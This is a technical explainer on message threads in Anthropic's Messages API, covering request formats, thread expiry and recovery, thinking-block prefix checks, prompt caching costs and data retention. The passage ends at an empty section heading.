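# Message threads in Anthropic's Messages API

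## Why an agent resends its whole conversation at every turn

A program uses the Messages API to send a conversation to Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, and receive the next message. Without a message thread, the program resends the whole conversation with every request. With a thread, it can send the conversation once and then send only new messages, while the server holds the rest for a few minutes. Anthropic announced the public beta of this feature on 2 November 2026 in *Make long-running agents faster with message threads*.

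Resending everything is still how the API works unless a developer asks for a thread, and it looks wasteful enough to need explaining.

### What a request contains

The client is the program that calls the API, such as a coding agent or a customer-service application. Its request names a Claude model, sets a maximum length for the answer, and supplies everything the model will read. A system prompt gives standing instructions, such as the conventions of a codebase. Tool definitions describe operations that Claude may ask for, such as running a shell command or editing a file. According to Anthropic's *Define tools*, these definitions go in their own top-level field in the request. The request also lists the messages in order, each with a role, which is "user" for what the client supplies and "assistant" for Claude's replies.

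The model processes all of this as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For Claude, a token averages about 3.5 English characters, according to Anthropic's *Glossary*. The context window is the number of tokens the model can take into account at once. Anthropic's *Context windows* lists everything that counts toward it: the system prompt, the tool definitions, every message with its tool results, images and documents, and the answer Claude is writing. Most current Claude models have a window of one million tokens, and some older ones have 200,000.

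The API is stateless, meaning it does not carry a conversation over from one request to the next. In an example from Anthropic's *Using the Messages API*, a client greets Claude in a request of 12 input tokens. To ask a follow-up question about language models, the client sends the greeting again, followed by Claude's one-word reply and the question, which brings the input to 30 tokens. If the client had sent only the question, Claude would have had no access to the greeting.

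This design has advantages for both the provider and the developer. Any of the provider's machines can take the next request, because none of them has to look up an earlier one. The client controls the history, so it can cut out a long tool result that no longer matters, go back ten messages and try a different path, or hand the conversation to another model. Anthropic also allows "synthetic" assistant messages, which Claude didn't write. A developer might put a couple of example answers in Claude's name at the start of a conversation so that later answers follow the same pattern.

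Recent models have narrowed this freedom somewhat. Claude's reasoning comes back to the client in "thinking blocks", each with a cryptographic signature, and the client has to return them unaltered along with its tool results. With Claude 5.1 and later models, the API may reject the request if the system prompt, the tools or an earlier message has changed since Claude produced the block, according to Anthropic's *Claude API errors*. The client can get past the error by stripping the affected blocks or telling the API to drop them, but the reasoning in them is then lost. To avoid the error, Anthropic advises developers to keep the history append-only. An agent that follows this advice never changes what it has already sent, so each request repeats the earlier material and adds a little to the end.

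### Four turns of a coding agent

An agent is a program that lets a model act through tools, which is why it sends so many requests. Claude cannot run anything on the client's machine. Anthropic's *How tool use works* describes a loop in which Claude replies with a structured request for a tool. The client runs the tool, then sends a new API request containing the original messages, Claude's reply and the tool's output. The loop repeats as long as Claude keeps asking for tools. One API request and its response make a turn.

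Anthropic's *How the agent loop works* has a small example, in which a user asks a coding agent to fix the failing tests in a file called auth.ts. The job takes four turns:

| Turn | Sent again | New in the request | Claude's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing | System prompt, tool definitions, the user's instruction | A call to run the tests |
| 2 | All of request 1 | Claude's call; the test output, with three failures | A call to read the source file and the test file |
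| 3 | All of request 2 | Claude's call; the contents of both files | A call to edit the source file and another to run the tests again |
| 4 | All of request 3 | Claude's two calls; the result of the edit and the passing tests | A sentence reporting the fix, with no tool call, which ends the loop |

By the end, the client has sent the system prompt, the tool definitions and the user's one-line instruction four times each, the first test output three times, and the contents of the two files twice.

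Some tools, including web search and web fetching, avoid this because Anthropic's servers run them and pass the results to Claude, so a single request from the client can cover several searches. But Anthropic says the vast majority of tool traffic goes to tools that developers define and run themselves. A coding agent working in a local repository generally has to use such tools, since the files and the shell are on the client's side.

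### How the upload grows

Resending the conversation isn't a problem over four turns. But a coding agent might make hundreds of requests in one session, as Anthropic notes, and the total upload grows much faster than the number of turns.

Let S be the number of tokens in the first request, and d the number that each turn adds, counting both Claude's reply and the tool output. The second request then holds S + d tokens, the third S + 2d, and request number k holds S + (k − 1)d. Over n turns the client sends

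nS + d · n(n − 1)/2

tokens in all. The second term grows roughly with the square of the number of turns, and in a long session it swamps the first. A client that sends only new content uploads S once and then d in each of the n − 1 later requests, which makes

S + (n − 1)d

at most. It is "at most" because part of each d is Claude's own reply, which the server produced and the client need not send back.

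Suppose an agent starts with 20,000 tokens of instructions, tool definitions and project notes, and adds 2,000 tokens per turn for 200 turns. If the client resends the whole conversation at every turn, it sends 43.8 million tokens, of which 4 million are the starting context and 39.8 million are the accumulated turns. Sending only new content would take at most 418,000 tokens, about a hundredth as much. The last full request, number 200, is also 418,000 tokens long because it contains everything the client sent in earlier requests.

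To turn tokens into megabytes, take the 3.5 characters per token from above and one byte per character, which holds for plain English text:

| Turns | Tokens sent, full history each time | Tokens sent, new content only (at most) | Megabytes, full history | Megabytes, new content only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.45 million | 118,000 | 12 | 0.4 |
| 200 | 43.8 million | 418,000 | 153 | 1.5 |
| 400 | 167.6 million | 818,000 | 587 | 2.9 |

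These numbers are rough. Source code and other languages have different ratios of bytes to tokens, and the formatting of the request adds some bytes. Turns also vary in size, and a large one adds more to the total the earlier it comes. If Claude asks for a 10,000-token file in turn 2 of a 200-turn session, the client sends the file in every request from the third to the last, 198 times, for a total of almost 2 million tokens, whereas it would send a file read in turn 199 only once. Long sessions may also use compaction, which replaces the earlier part of the conversation with a summary. If the client then stops sending the summarized messages, its requests shrink.

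Claude needs the whole conversation to write its next message, so not all of the repeated tokens in these totals are waste. Using a thread removes the repeated upload, but Claude still reads the whole conversation, so token usage stays the same.

### Why the upload matters for speed

Anthropic wants to improve time to first token (TTFT), the delay before the first piece of the answer appears. Definitions differ slightly on when this delay begins. Anthropic's glossary measures it from when the model receives the prompt. Read literally, that excludes the upload, although the same entry lists network conditions among the things that affect TTFT. *Time to first token*, by the research firm SemiAnalysis, measures from when the request is submitted to when the first generated token is returned, including time in a queue and the processing of the prompt. The earlier start is more useful for an agent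 because the client has to wait through the upload as well.

A person chatting with Claude waits for a first token once per question, while an agent waits once per turn and usually can't run the next tool until it has the response. Cutting one second from each wait in a 200-turn session would save three minutes and twenty seconds. The announcement reports a reduction of about 35% in the median wait for very long requests.

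Request number 200 in the example is about 1.5 MB, smaller than many phone photographs, so it isn't clear that text alone would cause a delay worth removing. Images are more likely to cause one.

### Screenshots and the request-size limit

An agent that operates a computer through its screen works from screenshots, which use few tokens for their size in bytes. According to Anthropic's *Vision*, Claude divides an image into squares of 28 by 28 pixels and counts each as one token, so a 1920 × 1080 screenshot makes 69 × 39 = 2,691 tokens on recent models. That many tokens of text would take up about 9 kilobytes, and a screenshot can easily be a hundred times that size. If the client puts the image directly in the request, it also has to write it in base64, which represents binary data as text and makes it a third larger, so a 750-kilobyte image file becomes 1 MB.

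Assuming each screenshot is 1 MB and each request after the first adds one, the client sends 4,950 MB of images over 100 turns, of which only 99 MB are new. The last request alone carries all 99 screenshots.

Developers already had a partial remedy in the Files API, a separate service for uploads. The client uploads an image once and then refers to it by an ID, so requests stay small however many images accumulate, which is why Anthropic recommends it for agents. But it doesn't reduce the ordinary text in the history, and developers have to manage a second set of uploads. It is also unavailable for images on Amazon Bedrock and on the version of Claude that Google operates, both of which accept images only as base64.

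The API also limits the size of each request, and a request over the limit fails with an error before it reaches the API servers. According to Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026), the maximum for the Messages API rose from 32 MB to 128 MB on 28 October 2026, five days before the beta of message threads. The new limit applies to Anthropic's own API, and other platforms set their own.

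The old 32 MB limit was already more than enough for text. Under the same assumption as before, a full context window of one million tokens comes to about 3.5 MB, a ninth of that limit. But the agent with the 1 MB screenshots would have reached the old limit at around its 33rd turn, when its images took up only about 86,000 tokens, less than a tenth of the window. Under the new limit it can hold almost 128 screenshots, or about 344,000 tokens, so it still reaches the size limit well before it fills the context window.

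The higher limit therefore allows larger single requests, but it does not reduce the repeated upload. An agent that uses the extra room will upload more per turn than it could before. A message thread reduces the repetition. The limit still matters with threads, because the client has to send the full conversation in one request to start a thread, and again if the thread expires.

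## How a message thread is created, continued and lost

To start a message thread, the client sends an ordinary request with the full conversation and one extra field, `thread`. The API answers as usual and also stores the conversation and Claude's reply under the response's ID. In the next request, the client sends that ID and anything new, such as a tool result. The API then puts the conversation back together and passes all of it to Claude.

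### The two requests

A request can either create a thread or continue one, and Cornelißen (2026), in *Claude API*, gives the format of each. For the agent that fixes the tests in auth.ts, the first three turns would look roughly like this, with IDs and contents shortened. The create request contains everything:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "system": "Follow the conventions of this codebase. ...",
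  "tools": [ ... ],
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": "Fix the failing tests in auth.ts" }
  ],
  "thread": { "type": "create" }
}
```

Claude replies with a call to run the tests. If that response has the ID `msg_01`, the client continues the thread with the test output:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": [
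      { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_01", "content": "3 tests failed: ..." }
    ] }
  ],
  "thread": { "type": "continue", "previous_message_id": "msg_01" }
}
```

Claude asks for the source file and the test file in a response with the ID `msg_02`, and the client returns both:

```json
{
  "model": "claude-opus-5-5",
  "max_tokens": 4096,
  "messages": [
    { "role": "user", "content": [
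      { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_02", "content": "(auth.ts)" },
      { "type": "tool_result", "tool_use_id": "toolu_03", "content": "(the test file)" }
    ] }
  ],
  "thread": { "type": "continue", "previous_message_id": "msg_02" }
}
```

The client doesn't send Claude's tool calls back, because the API stored them with the responses. `previous_message_id` is always the ID of the latest response, so it changes every turn. OpenAI's API has a similar field, `previous_response_id`.

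Every request in a thread also needs the beta header `message-threads-2026-08-12`, a line sent with the request to opt in to the feature. According to Digital Matters' *Claude API Message Threads* (2026), which also documents this header, a continue request must leave out `system` and `tools` because the thread takes both from the create request. If either field is present, even with the value `null`, the API returns a 400 error. Some programs write every unset field as `null` in their JSON, so they will fail on their second turn.

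A continue request includes the `model` field, but the client can't use it to switch models. Cornelißen gives `model` and `thinking`, which controls Claude's reasoning, as examples of fields that stay fixed for the life of the thread, but doesn't list them all. The client still has to set cache markers, which control prompt caching.

A thread's fixed system prompt and tools could be awkward for an agent that needs a new instruction halfway through a job. Outside threads, the Messages API lets a client using a recent model add a message with the role "system" after a user turn, with the same authority as the system prompt. Since 22 September 2026, such a message can also define a new tool, in a separate beta. Both additions go into the list of messages, so they would fit the format of a continue request. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Cornelißen confirms that threads accept them, so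 a developer who depends on this should test it first.

### Expiry and recovery

A thread expires five minutes after its last request. According to Cornelißen, each stored response also restarts the five minutes. Claude Opus 5.5 can take minutes to write a long response, which can run to 128,000 tokens. If the five minutes restart when the API stores the finished response, the client still has the full time to run a tool and return the result.

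When the API can't continue a thread, it returns a 404 error with the code `thread_not_found`. The client then sends a new create request containing the system prompt, the tool definitions, the whole history and the messages it had just tried to add. Claude's answer comes back with a new ID, and the client continues from there. The API can return a 404 for other reasons, and the example in Anthropic's general description of errors has the type `not_found_error`. A client should therefore check for `thread_not_found` before it sends everything again.

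Anthropic's documentation describes threads as "best-effort", according to Cornelißen. The API tries to keep a thread for five minutes but doesn't guarantee it. Since the thread exists only in memory, a server restart could plausibly end it early. A program that relies on the server's copy will eventually lose the conversation, so the client has to keep a complete copy and be able to resend it at any turn, even one that comes a second after the last.

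Anthropic's client libraries (SDKs) include a helper that carries out this restart once automatically, but it can only resend a history that the client still has. The new create request can also fail, for example because of a rate limit, and the program has to handle that failure.

Pauses longer than five minutes are common in agent work. Suppose the test suite for auth.ts takes twelve minutes to run. The thread from the first request expires before the client has any test output, so the second request must contain the full conversation. The third request sends the contents of two files, which the client can read in a moment, so it can continue the thread. The client then runs the tests again, and the thread expires before the fourth request. Three of the four requests therefore upload the full conversation. The thread would also expire if a person took six minutes to approve a command.

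The client can at least avoid the failed attempts by recording when the last response arrived and, after a long pause, sending a create request without waiting for a 404.

It could also keep the thread alive by returning "still running" as an interim tool result every four minutes. A twelve-minute run would need two of these, and Claude would read the whole conversation each time. For the 418,000-token conversation in the earlier example, at Claude Opus 5.5's price of $4 per million input tokens, the two extra requests would cost about $3.34 before any caching discount and save an upload of about 1.5 MB. That's a poor trade for text, although it might be a better one for a conversation with 99 MB of screenshots.

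Screenshots cause a different problem in a long-lived thread. Each continue request is small, so an agent that adds a 1 MB image per turn could go on well past 128 turns. But by then the full conversation exceeds the 128 MB request limit of Anthropic's own API. If the thread expires, the create request fails with a 413 error, and the client has to shrink the history to continue. The API may stop the agent earlier by limiting the total size of a thread, but neither the announcement nor Cornelißen mentions such a limit. A client can avoid this failure by tracking the size of its own copy of the conversation and keeping it small enough to send in one request.

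### Why the client's copy has to be exact

A rebuilt conversation has to match the original closely because the API checks that each thinking block's prefix (the system prompt, tools and earlier messages) is unchanged. According to Anthropic's *Preserved thinking*, a change in the prefix invalidates that block and every later one. Anthropic introduced the check to make distillation (training another model on Claude's output) harder.

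While a thread exists, the client is unlikely to fail this check because it sends only new messages. Failure is more likely when the thread is lost and the client resends the whole history.

Suppose an agent's system prompt includes today's date. The agent starts a thread at 11 p.m. and works past midnight without trouble because the server still holds the original prompt. At 12:30 a.m. the user takes a break, and the thread expires. The client then builds a new create request with the new date in the system prompt. This changes the prefix of every thinking block in the conversation, so they all fail the check. The fault was in the client's code from the start. If the client had resent everything at each turn, the error would have appeared about half an hour earlier, with the first request after midnight.

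Anthropic lists other client behaviors that break the prefix. Some clients reread the project's instructions, which may have changed since the first turn. Others add tools from a plugin that connected late, re-encode old images, or rebuild a saved session from templates. Clients can avoid these problems by saving exactly what the create request contained and replaying it.

The client also has to save Claude's responses exactly as it received them, including the thinking blocks. This is easy to neglect in a thread because the client doesn't immediately need the saved copy. A copy without any thinking blocks passes the check because it has no blocks to reject, but Claude then continues without its earlier reasoning.

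Whether a changed prefix causes an error depends on the account and the model. For Claude Fable 5.1, the API enforces the check by default on accounts created on or after 31 August 2026, and on older accounts only if the request asks for it. For Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, released on 9 November, the API enforces the check on every account. A developer with an older account and an older model may therefore see no errors in testing while customers with newer accounts do. On an older account, another beta header, `thinking-binding-controls-2026-08-01`, makes the API flag blocks that fail the check without otherwise changing its behavior. A useful test would be to send this header, deliberately abandon a healthy thread, and rebuild it.

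On Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, only the account that produced a thinking block, or an account linked to it, can use the block. If a company rebuilds a thread on an unlinked account, the thread loses its earlier reasoning.

### Edited histories and changes of model

To shorten the conversation or return to an earlier point in it, the client has to edit its own copy and create a new thread from it, because a continue request has no published field for removing or altering what the server holds. Creating the new thread requires one full upload. On models with the prefix check, the edit also invalidates any thinking blocks that come after it.

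Compaction can shorten a conversation while keeping some of the reasoning. When the API does the summarizing, the checked prefix starts at the most recent summary, according to *Preserved thinking*. Thinking blocks after that point can stay valid, even though the earlier material is gone. Anthropic also has a feature that clears old tool results on the server. It isn't clear whether either feature works inside a thread, because neither the announcement nor Cornelißen's article covers this.

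Changing the model also requires a new thread. Cornelißen doesn't describe what happens if a continue request names a different model, but the model field is fixed, so the client should not expect the switch to work. It has to send the full history in a create request to the new model. This makes threads a bad fit for programs that route easy turns to a cheap model and hard ones to an expensive model. A program that switches at every turn uploads the full conversation each time and gains nothing from using threads.

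Reasoning may be lost when a conversation switches models. On Anthropic's own API, Claude Fable 5.2 can read thinking blocks from other models, including Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5. When a conversation moves from Fable 5.2 to a model outside the 5.2 generation, the API leaves out the blocks that Fable 5.2 produced, and the request still succeeds. The client should still keep those blocks in its copy. Anthropic's guidance for Fable 5.1 is to keep sending the full history, because the blocks become readable again when the conversation returns to the model that wrote them.

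### Branches and lost responses

It is unclear whether a client can branch a thread by continuing twice from the same response. An agent might want to do this to try two fixes for the same bug, both starting from `msg_02`. This might work, because the API stores the conversation under a response's ID, and nothing about the request format prevents a client from using an ID twice. But the API might equally keep only the latest state of each thread and discard `msg_02` once `msg_03` exists. The published instructions cover only continuing from the last response. Anthropic's announcement and release notes don't settle whether branching works, and neither does Cornelißen.

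A client that needs branches can create a separate thread for each one instead of reusing an old ID. This requires a full upload per branch, and each branch then has its own chain of IDs. A client that tries the old ID first has to treat `thread_not_found` as a normal result.

The same uncertainty affects a response that gets lost in transit. Suppose the client continues from `msg_02` and the API stores Claude's answer as `msg_03`, but the connection drops before the client receives that ID. The client can repeat its request with `msg_02`, which amounts to a second continuation from the same response, or it can create a new thread from its own copy of the conversation. Only creating a new thread is sure to work, so a sensible client would do that if the repeat fails.

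In both cases Claude writes a new answer, which may differ from the lost one. This does no harm with tools that run on the client's side, because the client never received the call and so never ran the tool. But a web search on Anthropic's servers may run twice.

With streaming, the connection can also fail after the client has received only part of the answer. Anthropic warns that an error can arrive even after the API has reported success with a 200 status. The client may then know the new ID without having the complete answer. Continuing from that ID would be risky even if the API allowed it, because the client's copy would be incomplete and the client might not know which tool Claude had asked for. It is safer to discard the fragment and go back to the last complete response.

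### Session threads and agent memory

Anthropic also uses the word "thread" in Claude Managed Agents, a service in which Anthropic hosts the agent and runs its loop. A session is one run of an agent. According to Anthropic's *Threads*, each session has a primary thread and may have child threads, which a coordinating agent starts. Each session thread is a line of work with its own ID, and a developer can list, interrupt and archive these threads. A message thread belongs to the Messages API, where the client runs the loop and identifies the thread only by its latest response.

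Anthropic's *Features overview* describes a memory tool that lets Claude save information in files and read it in later conversations. Managed Agents can also use memory stores, which are collections of text documents that persist between sessions.

| | What it holds | Where | How long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message thread | The exact conversation, with system prompt and tools | In the memory of Anthropic's servers | Usable for five minutes after the last request |
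| Session thread | One agent's work within a Managed Agents session | In the Managed Agents service | Transcripts stay until the customer deletes them |
| Memory tool | Notes that Claude chose to write | In storage that the client provides | As long as the client keeps the files |
| Memory store | Documents that an agent reads and writes | In the Managed Agents service | Across sessions |

Claude reads the same conversation whether the client sends it or the server supplies it from a message thread, so a thread gives Claude no knowledge it would otherwise lack. Unlike a thread, memory can give Claude information from a conversation last week. The server deletes a thread's contents within an hour of last use. If a thread disappears, the client can restore everything from its own copy.

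### Where threads are available

Message threads work on Anthropic's own API, on Claude Platform on AWS, in Microsoft Foundry, and on the version of Claude on Google Cloud that Anthropic operates. They aren't available on Amazon Bedrock, as Digital Matters points out, or on the version that Google operates. According to Anthropic's *API and data retention*, Anthropic is the data processor on the four platforms that have threads, and the cloud provider is the data processor on the other two. That is a likely reason those two don't have threads, since a thread requires someone to store customers' conversations between requests, but Anthropic hasn't given a reason. Organizations that use the API under Anthropic's arrangement for US health data (HIPAA) can't use threads on any platform.

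The two accounts of the documentation differ on which models the beta covers. Digital Matters says "every model", whereas Cornelißen says all current models back to the 4.5 generation. They probably mean the same set. When the beta began, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was already due to be retired on 30 November, and by early December Anthropic had retired it and deprecated Claude Opus 4.5. If the 4.5 models were the oldest still in service in November, both descriptions cover the same models. They could differ only on a model older than 4.5 that some platform still serves. Both include Opus 4.5 and any later model that was available in early November. Claude Fable 5.2 came out a week after the beta began, and its release notes mention no exception for threads.

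In a developer's own program, threads are off until a request includes the `thread` field. Anthropic says they are "on by default" for most users of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code also manages the thinking blocks itself, so its users should avoid the prefix errors that a developer's own client can get after a thread is lost.

Anthropic doesn't explain in the announcement who falls outside "most". People who run Claude Code through Amazon Bedrock must be among them, because Bedrock doesn't offer threads. Organizations with a zero data retention agreement may be too, because the agreement doesn't cover threads, but this is a guess. Neither the announcement nor Cornelißen mentions a setting that turns threads off in Claude Code. An organization that needs threads off should ask Anthropic before relying on the default.

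## Message threads and prompt caching: what is sent, what is read and what is billed

Message threads shrink requests from megabytes to kilobytes but leave the bill the same. The client uploads less, but Claude still reads and writes the same number of tokens at the same price. Prompt caching is a separate feature that does change the price per token. It is easy to confuse with threads because both deal with the repeated part of a conversation.

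For example, an agent on Claude Opus 5.5 might have a conversation of 700,000 tokens, and its next turn might add 2,000 more for Claude's last tool call and the tool's output. Without a thread, the client uploads all 702,000 tokens, about 2.5 MB of text. With a thread, it uploads only the tool output, which is less than 7 KB. In both cases Claude reads 702,000 tokens and the customer pays for them. Most of them cost $0.20 per million if they are read from the cache and $4 per million if they are not.

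### What the cache stores

Before Claude writes anything, it processes the input, a stage called prefill. A large language model consists of a stack of layers, and in each layer it computes three lists of numbers for every token: a query, a key and a value. The model compares a token's query with the keys of that token and all earlier ones, which gives each of them a weight, and then adds up their values in proportion. For the token at position i, the result is

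Σ wᵢⱼ vⱼ, summed over all j ≤ i, with wᵢⱼ proportional to exp(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d),

where q, k and v are the query, key and value and d is the length of a key. The next layer computes its own queries, keys and values from these results.

This is the standard design, and Claude's may differ in detail, but Anthropic's *Prompt caching* mentions "KV cache representations", which are stored keys and values.

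Because the sum covers only the current and earlier tokens, adding text to the end of a conversation doesn't change any key or value the model has already computed. The server can store these and compute keys and values only for the new tokens. Changing a token in the middle changes only that token's key and value in the first layer, but its value then goes into the results for later tokens, so their keys and values change from the second layer on. The server can therefore reuse stored keys and values only for a prefix that is identical from the first token.

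Claude still reads the whole prompt when part of it is cached. It compares the queries of the 2,000 new tokens with the keys of the 700,000 old ones, and Anthropic says the response is the same as it would be without caching.

### Markers, lifetimes and prices

A client switches caching on by putting a `cache_control` marker on a block of content, such as a message's text or a tool result. The API then stores the prefix that ends at that block, in the order tools, system prompt, messages. On the next request it goes through these steps:

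1. It computes a hash (a short fingerprint) of the prefix up to the marker and looks for a stored entry that matches.
2. If it finds none, it moves back one block at a time and tries again, checking at most 20 positions.
3. It reuses the longest match it finds, processes everything after it, and stores a new entry at the marker.

A request can have up to four markers. The client can also put a single `cache_control` field at the top level of the request, which counts as one of the four. According to Anthropic's *Create a Message*, this field marks the last block that the API can cache.

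A client that adds 20 or more positions in one request can miss the cache because of the 20-position limit. If the last entry ends at block 15 and the next request has its only marker on block 35, the API checks blocks 35 to 16 and stops one block short of the entry. It doesn't return an error, and the customer pays for the whole prompt again. Parallel tool calls rarely cause this, because the API counts a run of consecutive calls as one position and a run of consecutive results as another.

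An entry lasts five minutes by default, or an hour at a higher price, and each use restarts the clock. Anthropic's *Pricing* gives these rates for Opus 5.5:

| Input tokens | Price per million | Multiple of the base price |
|---|---|---|
| Not cached | $4.00 | 1 |
| Written to the five-minute cache | $5.00 | 1.25 |
| Written to the one-hour cache | $8.00 | 2 |
| Read from the cache | $0.20 | 0.05 |

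The write multiples are the same for every Claude model, but the read multiple is 0.1 for most models, 0.05 for Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.025 for Fable 5.2. Reading a cached token therefore costs the same on Fable 5.2 as on Opus 5.5, although an uncached token costs twice as much on Fable 5.2.

### Markers in a thread

Starting a thread doesn't turn on caching. Cornelißen says the client still has to set its own cache markers, up to the usual limit of four per request.

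The top-level field looks like the easiest choice for a continue request. The last block of the request is also the last block of the rebuilt conversation, so the marker should end up where it would without a thread. The backward search should then reach the entry from the previous turn. If a turn adds more than 20 blocks, such as a batch of page images, the search could still miss that entry. A second marker on the first new block should fix this, since the API searches back from each marker.

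The published descriptions don't settle whether markers from earlier requests stay in force and count toward the limit. A client may have marked the system prompt in the create request, and it can't repeat that marker later because a continue request has to leave out `system`. If the old marker lapses, little is lost, because the newer marker covers a longer prefix that includes the system prompt. If old markers stay in force and count toward the limit, a client that marks one block per turn would get an error on its fifth request. Cornelißen's "per request" suggests that they don't count, and a five-turn test would settle the question.

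The response's `usage` field shows whether caching worked. It reports how many tokens were read from the cache, written to it, or neither. For the example turn, these numbers should be 700,000, 2,000 and zero. If no tokens are read from the cache in the middle of a session, caching isn't working, even if the requests have become small.

### The four combinations

For the example turn, assuming that any cache entry from the previous turn is still alive:

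| | Upload | Tokens to compute in prefill | Wait for the first token | Input cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No thread, no cache | 2.5 MB | 702,000 | Longest | $2.81 |
| Thread, no cache | Under 7 KB | 702,000 | Shorter by the repeated upload and its handling | $2.81 |
| No thread, cache | 2.5 MB | 2,000 | Shorter by most of the prefill | $0.15 |
| Thread and cache | Under 7 KB | 2,000 | Shortest | $0.15 |

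Without caching, the input costs 702,000 × $4 / 1,000,000 = $2.808. With caching, reading the history costs 700,000 × $0.20 / 1,000,000 = $0.14 and writing the new tokens costs 2,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 = $0.01. Both costs are the same whether the client sends the history or the server supplies it. Output is extra, at $20 per million tokens, with or without a thread. Opus 5.5 has the same rates across its whole context window, so there is no surcharge for long conversations.

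The gap is just as wide over a full session. In the earlier example of a 200-turn agent, Claude reads 43.8 million input tokens in total, which cost $175.20 without caching. With caching, the API writes each of the 418,000 distinct tokens to the cache once, for $2.09, and reads the other 43.4 million from it, for $8.68, for a total of $10.77.

A thread can still lower the bill indirectly if the client has been invalidating its own cache. Anthropic warns that some programming languages, including Swift and Go, can change the order of fields when they write JSON. If a client resends Claude's old tool calls with the fields in a different order each time, the prefix no longer matches the cache. The API then writes all 702,000 tokens to the cache again, and the example turn costs $3.51. A thread avoids this because the client doesn't resend those calls.

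### When the cache and the thread expire separately

The cache and the thread both last five minutes, but the cache's five minutes start when the request that last used it begins, and the thread's start when the API stores the response. If Claude takes four minutes to answer, the client has about one minute left to use the cache but the full five to continue the thread. If the client then takes two minutes to run a tool, it can still continue the thread with a tiny request, but it pays $3.51 because the cache has expired.

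With the one-hour cache, the thread can expire before the cache does. After a twelve-minute test run, the thread is gone and the client has to upload everything again, but if the new create request matches the old conversation exactly, the API should read it from the cache, and the turn would cost about $0.16. A copy of the history without Claude's thinking blocks wouldn't match, which is another reason to save responses exactly as they arrived.

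Caching also makes it worth sending interim messages to keep a thread alive during a long tool run, mainly because they keep the cache from expiring. Without caching, sending "still running" twice in a 418,000-token conversation costs about $3.34, which is too much to spend on a 1.5 MB upload. With a five-minute cache, the two interim requests and the final one cost about $0.25 in total for input. If the client sends no interim messages, the cache expires and the final request alone costs $2.09.

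### Why sending less doesn't cost less

Message threads cut uploads by more than 99%, but they don't reduce how much Claude reads, because the server adds the rest of the conversation before the model sees the request. Anthropic charges for what Claude reads, so the smaller upload doesn't by itself lower the bill.

Anthropic charges by the token, not by the size of the upload, so the argument doesn't hold. The 1 MB screenshot from earlier is 2,691 tokens and costs about one cent on Opus 5.5, while 1 MB of English text is roughly 286,000 tokens and costs $1.14.

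Claude Haiku 5.5 is an even clearer case because its input price rises from $0.10 to $0.50 per million tokens when the prompt exceeds 100,000 tokens. Anthropic counts all input tokens toward that threshold, including those read from the cache. A continue request that uploads 2,000 tokens to a 700,000-token conversation should therefore be billed at the higher price.

A better argument is that threads save Anthropic some work, and it could pass the savings on to customers. Digital Matters quotes the documentation as saying that without a thread the API "validates and tokenizes all of it again" on every turn. But Anthropic also takes on the cost of holding conversations in memory, and it hasn't published figures for the savings or the cost. For now the standard token rates apply. Customers might save a little on hosting if the company that hosts their client charges for outgoing traffic.

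### How to reduce what Claude reads

To give Claude fewer tokens, something has to come out of the conversation. Anthropic offers two ways to do this, context editing and compaction.

Anthropic's *Context editing* describes a setting that clears old tool results once the prompt passes a threshold, by default 100,000 tokens. The API removes the oldest results first, keeps the three most recent tool uses, and leaves a placeholder to show that something was removed. A second setting clears old thinking blocks. Both work on the server before the prompt reaches Claude, and the client keeps its full history. Context editing is thus the opposite of a thread, because it reduces what Claude reads but not what the client uploads.

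Once the API clears the contents of a file, Claude can no longer see them and may have to read the file again. Clearing also changes the prefix, which invalidates the cache. Suppose the API clears 400,000 of the 702,000 tokens in the example and has to write the remaining 302,000 to the cache again. That turn costs $1.51 instead of $0.15, and each later turn saves about $0.08, so it takes 17 more turns to break even. Without caching, clearing the same tokens saves $1.60 on every turn. Cheaper cache reads therefore weaken the financial case for clearing, but Anthropic also recommends it because irrelevant material makes Claude less focused.

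An agent that stays above the threshold could lose its cache repeatedly, as each new tool result pushes out an old one. The `clear_at_least` setting reduces this risk by making the API wait until it can remove a minimum number of tokens at once.

Compaction replaces the conversation history with a summary written by Claude, which shortens both the upload and what Claude reads. In Anthropic's example, a conversation of nearly 100,000 tokens shrinks to two or three thousand. Switching a thread to the summary would presumably require a new create request.

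Compaction can recover its cost much sooner than clearing. If Claude can read the history from the cache, a 3,000-token summary of the example conversation costs about $0.21. With 20,000 tokens of instructions and tools still in place, the savings cover that cost by the agent's third turn. Having a cheaper model write the summary can cost more, because a different model can't use the stored keys and values. Claude Sonnet 5.5 costs half as much as Opus 5.5 per uncached token, but it would have to read the whole history uncached, for about $1.40.

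After compaction, Claude can no longer see details that the summary leaves out, such as an error message or a variable name. Anthropic considers compaction less suitable for tasks that depend on precise recall of early details or on the exact state of many variables. It suits work that leaves its results in files, where Claude can look them up again. With context editing, Claude can similarly save notes with the memory tool before old results disappear.

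### What rate limits count

Threads don't change rate limits, which cap how much a customer can use the API in a given period. Caching lets a customer process more input within those limits, because Anthropic doesn't count cache hits toward them. Under a hypothetical limit of two million input tokens per minute, a customer without caching could run the example turn only twice a minute, with or without a thread. With caching, each turn counts as 2,000 tokens, and the customer would probably reach the request limit before the token limit.

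## Data retention: what the server keeps and for how long

Between requests, Anthropic's servers keep a copy of the conversation in a message thread. According to Anthropic, the copy includes the system prompt, tool definitions and messages. It therefore contains Claude's replies and everything the agent has read, such as source code, screenshots or customer records. The server holds the copy in memory, encrypted with a server-managed key, and never writes it to durable storage.

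Anthropic may keep a conversation even when there is no thread, because a stateless service can still log what passes through it. By default, Anthropic deletes API customers' inputs and outputs within 30 days. Its developer documentation instead describes conversation content as "not retained by default", except with certain models. But the Claude Console, where customers manage their accounts, labels the ordinary setting "Standard data retention (30-day retention)". A customer with no special arrangement should therefore assume that a conversation may stay on Anthropic's systems for up to 30 days.

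For that customer a thread changes very little. It matters more to organizations that have agreed stricter terms with Anthropic.

### Expiry and deletion

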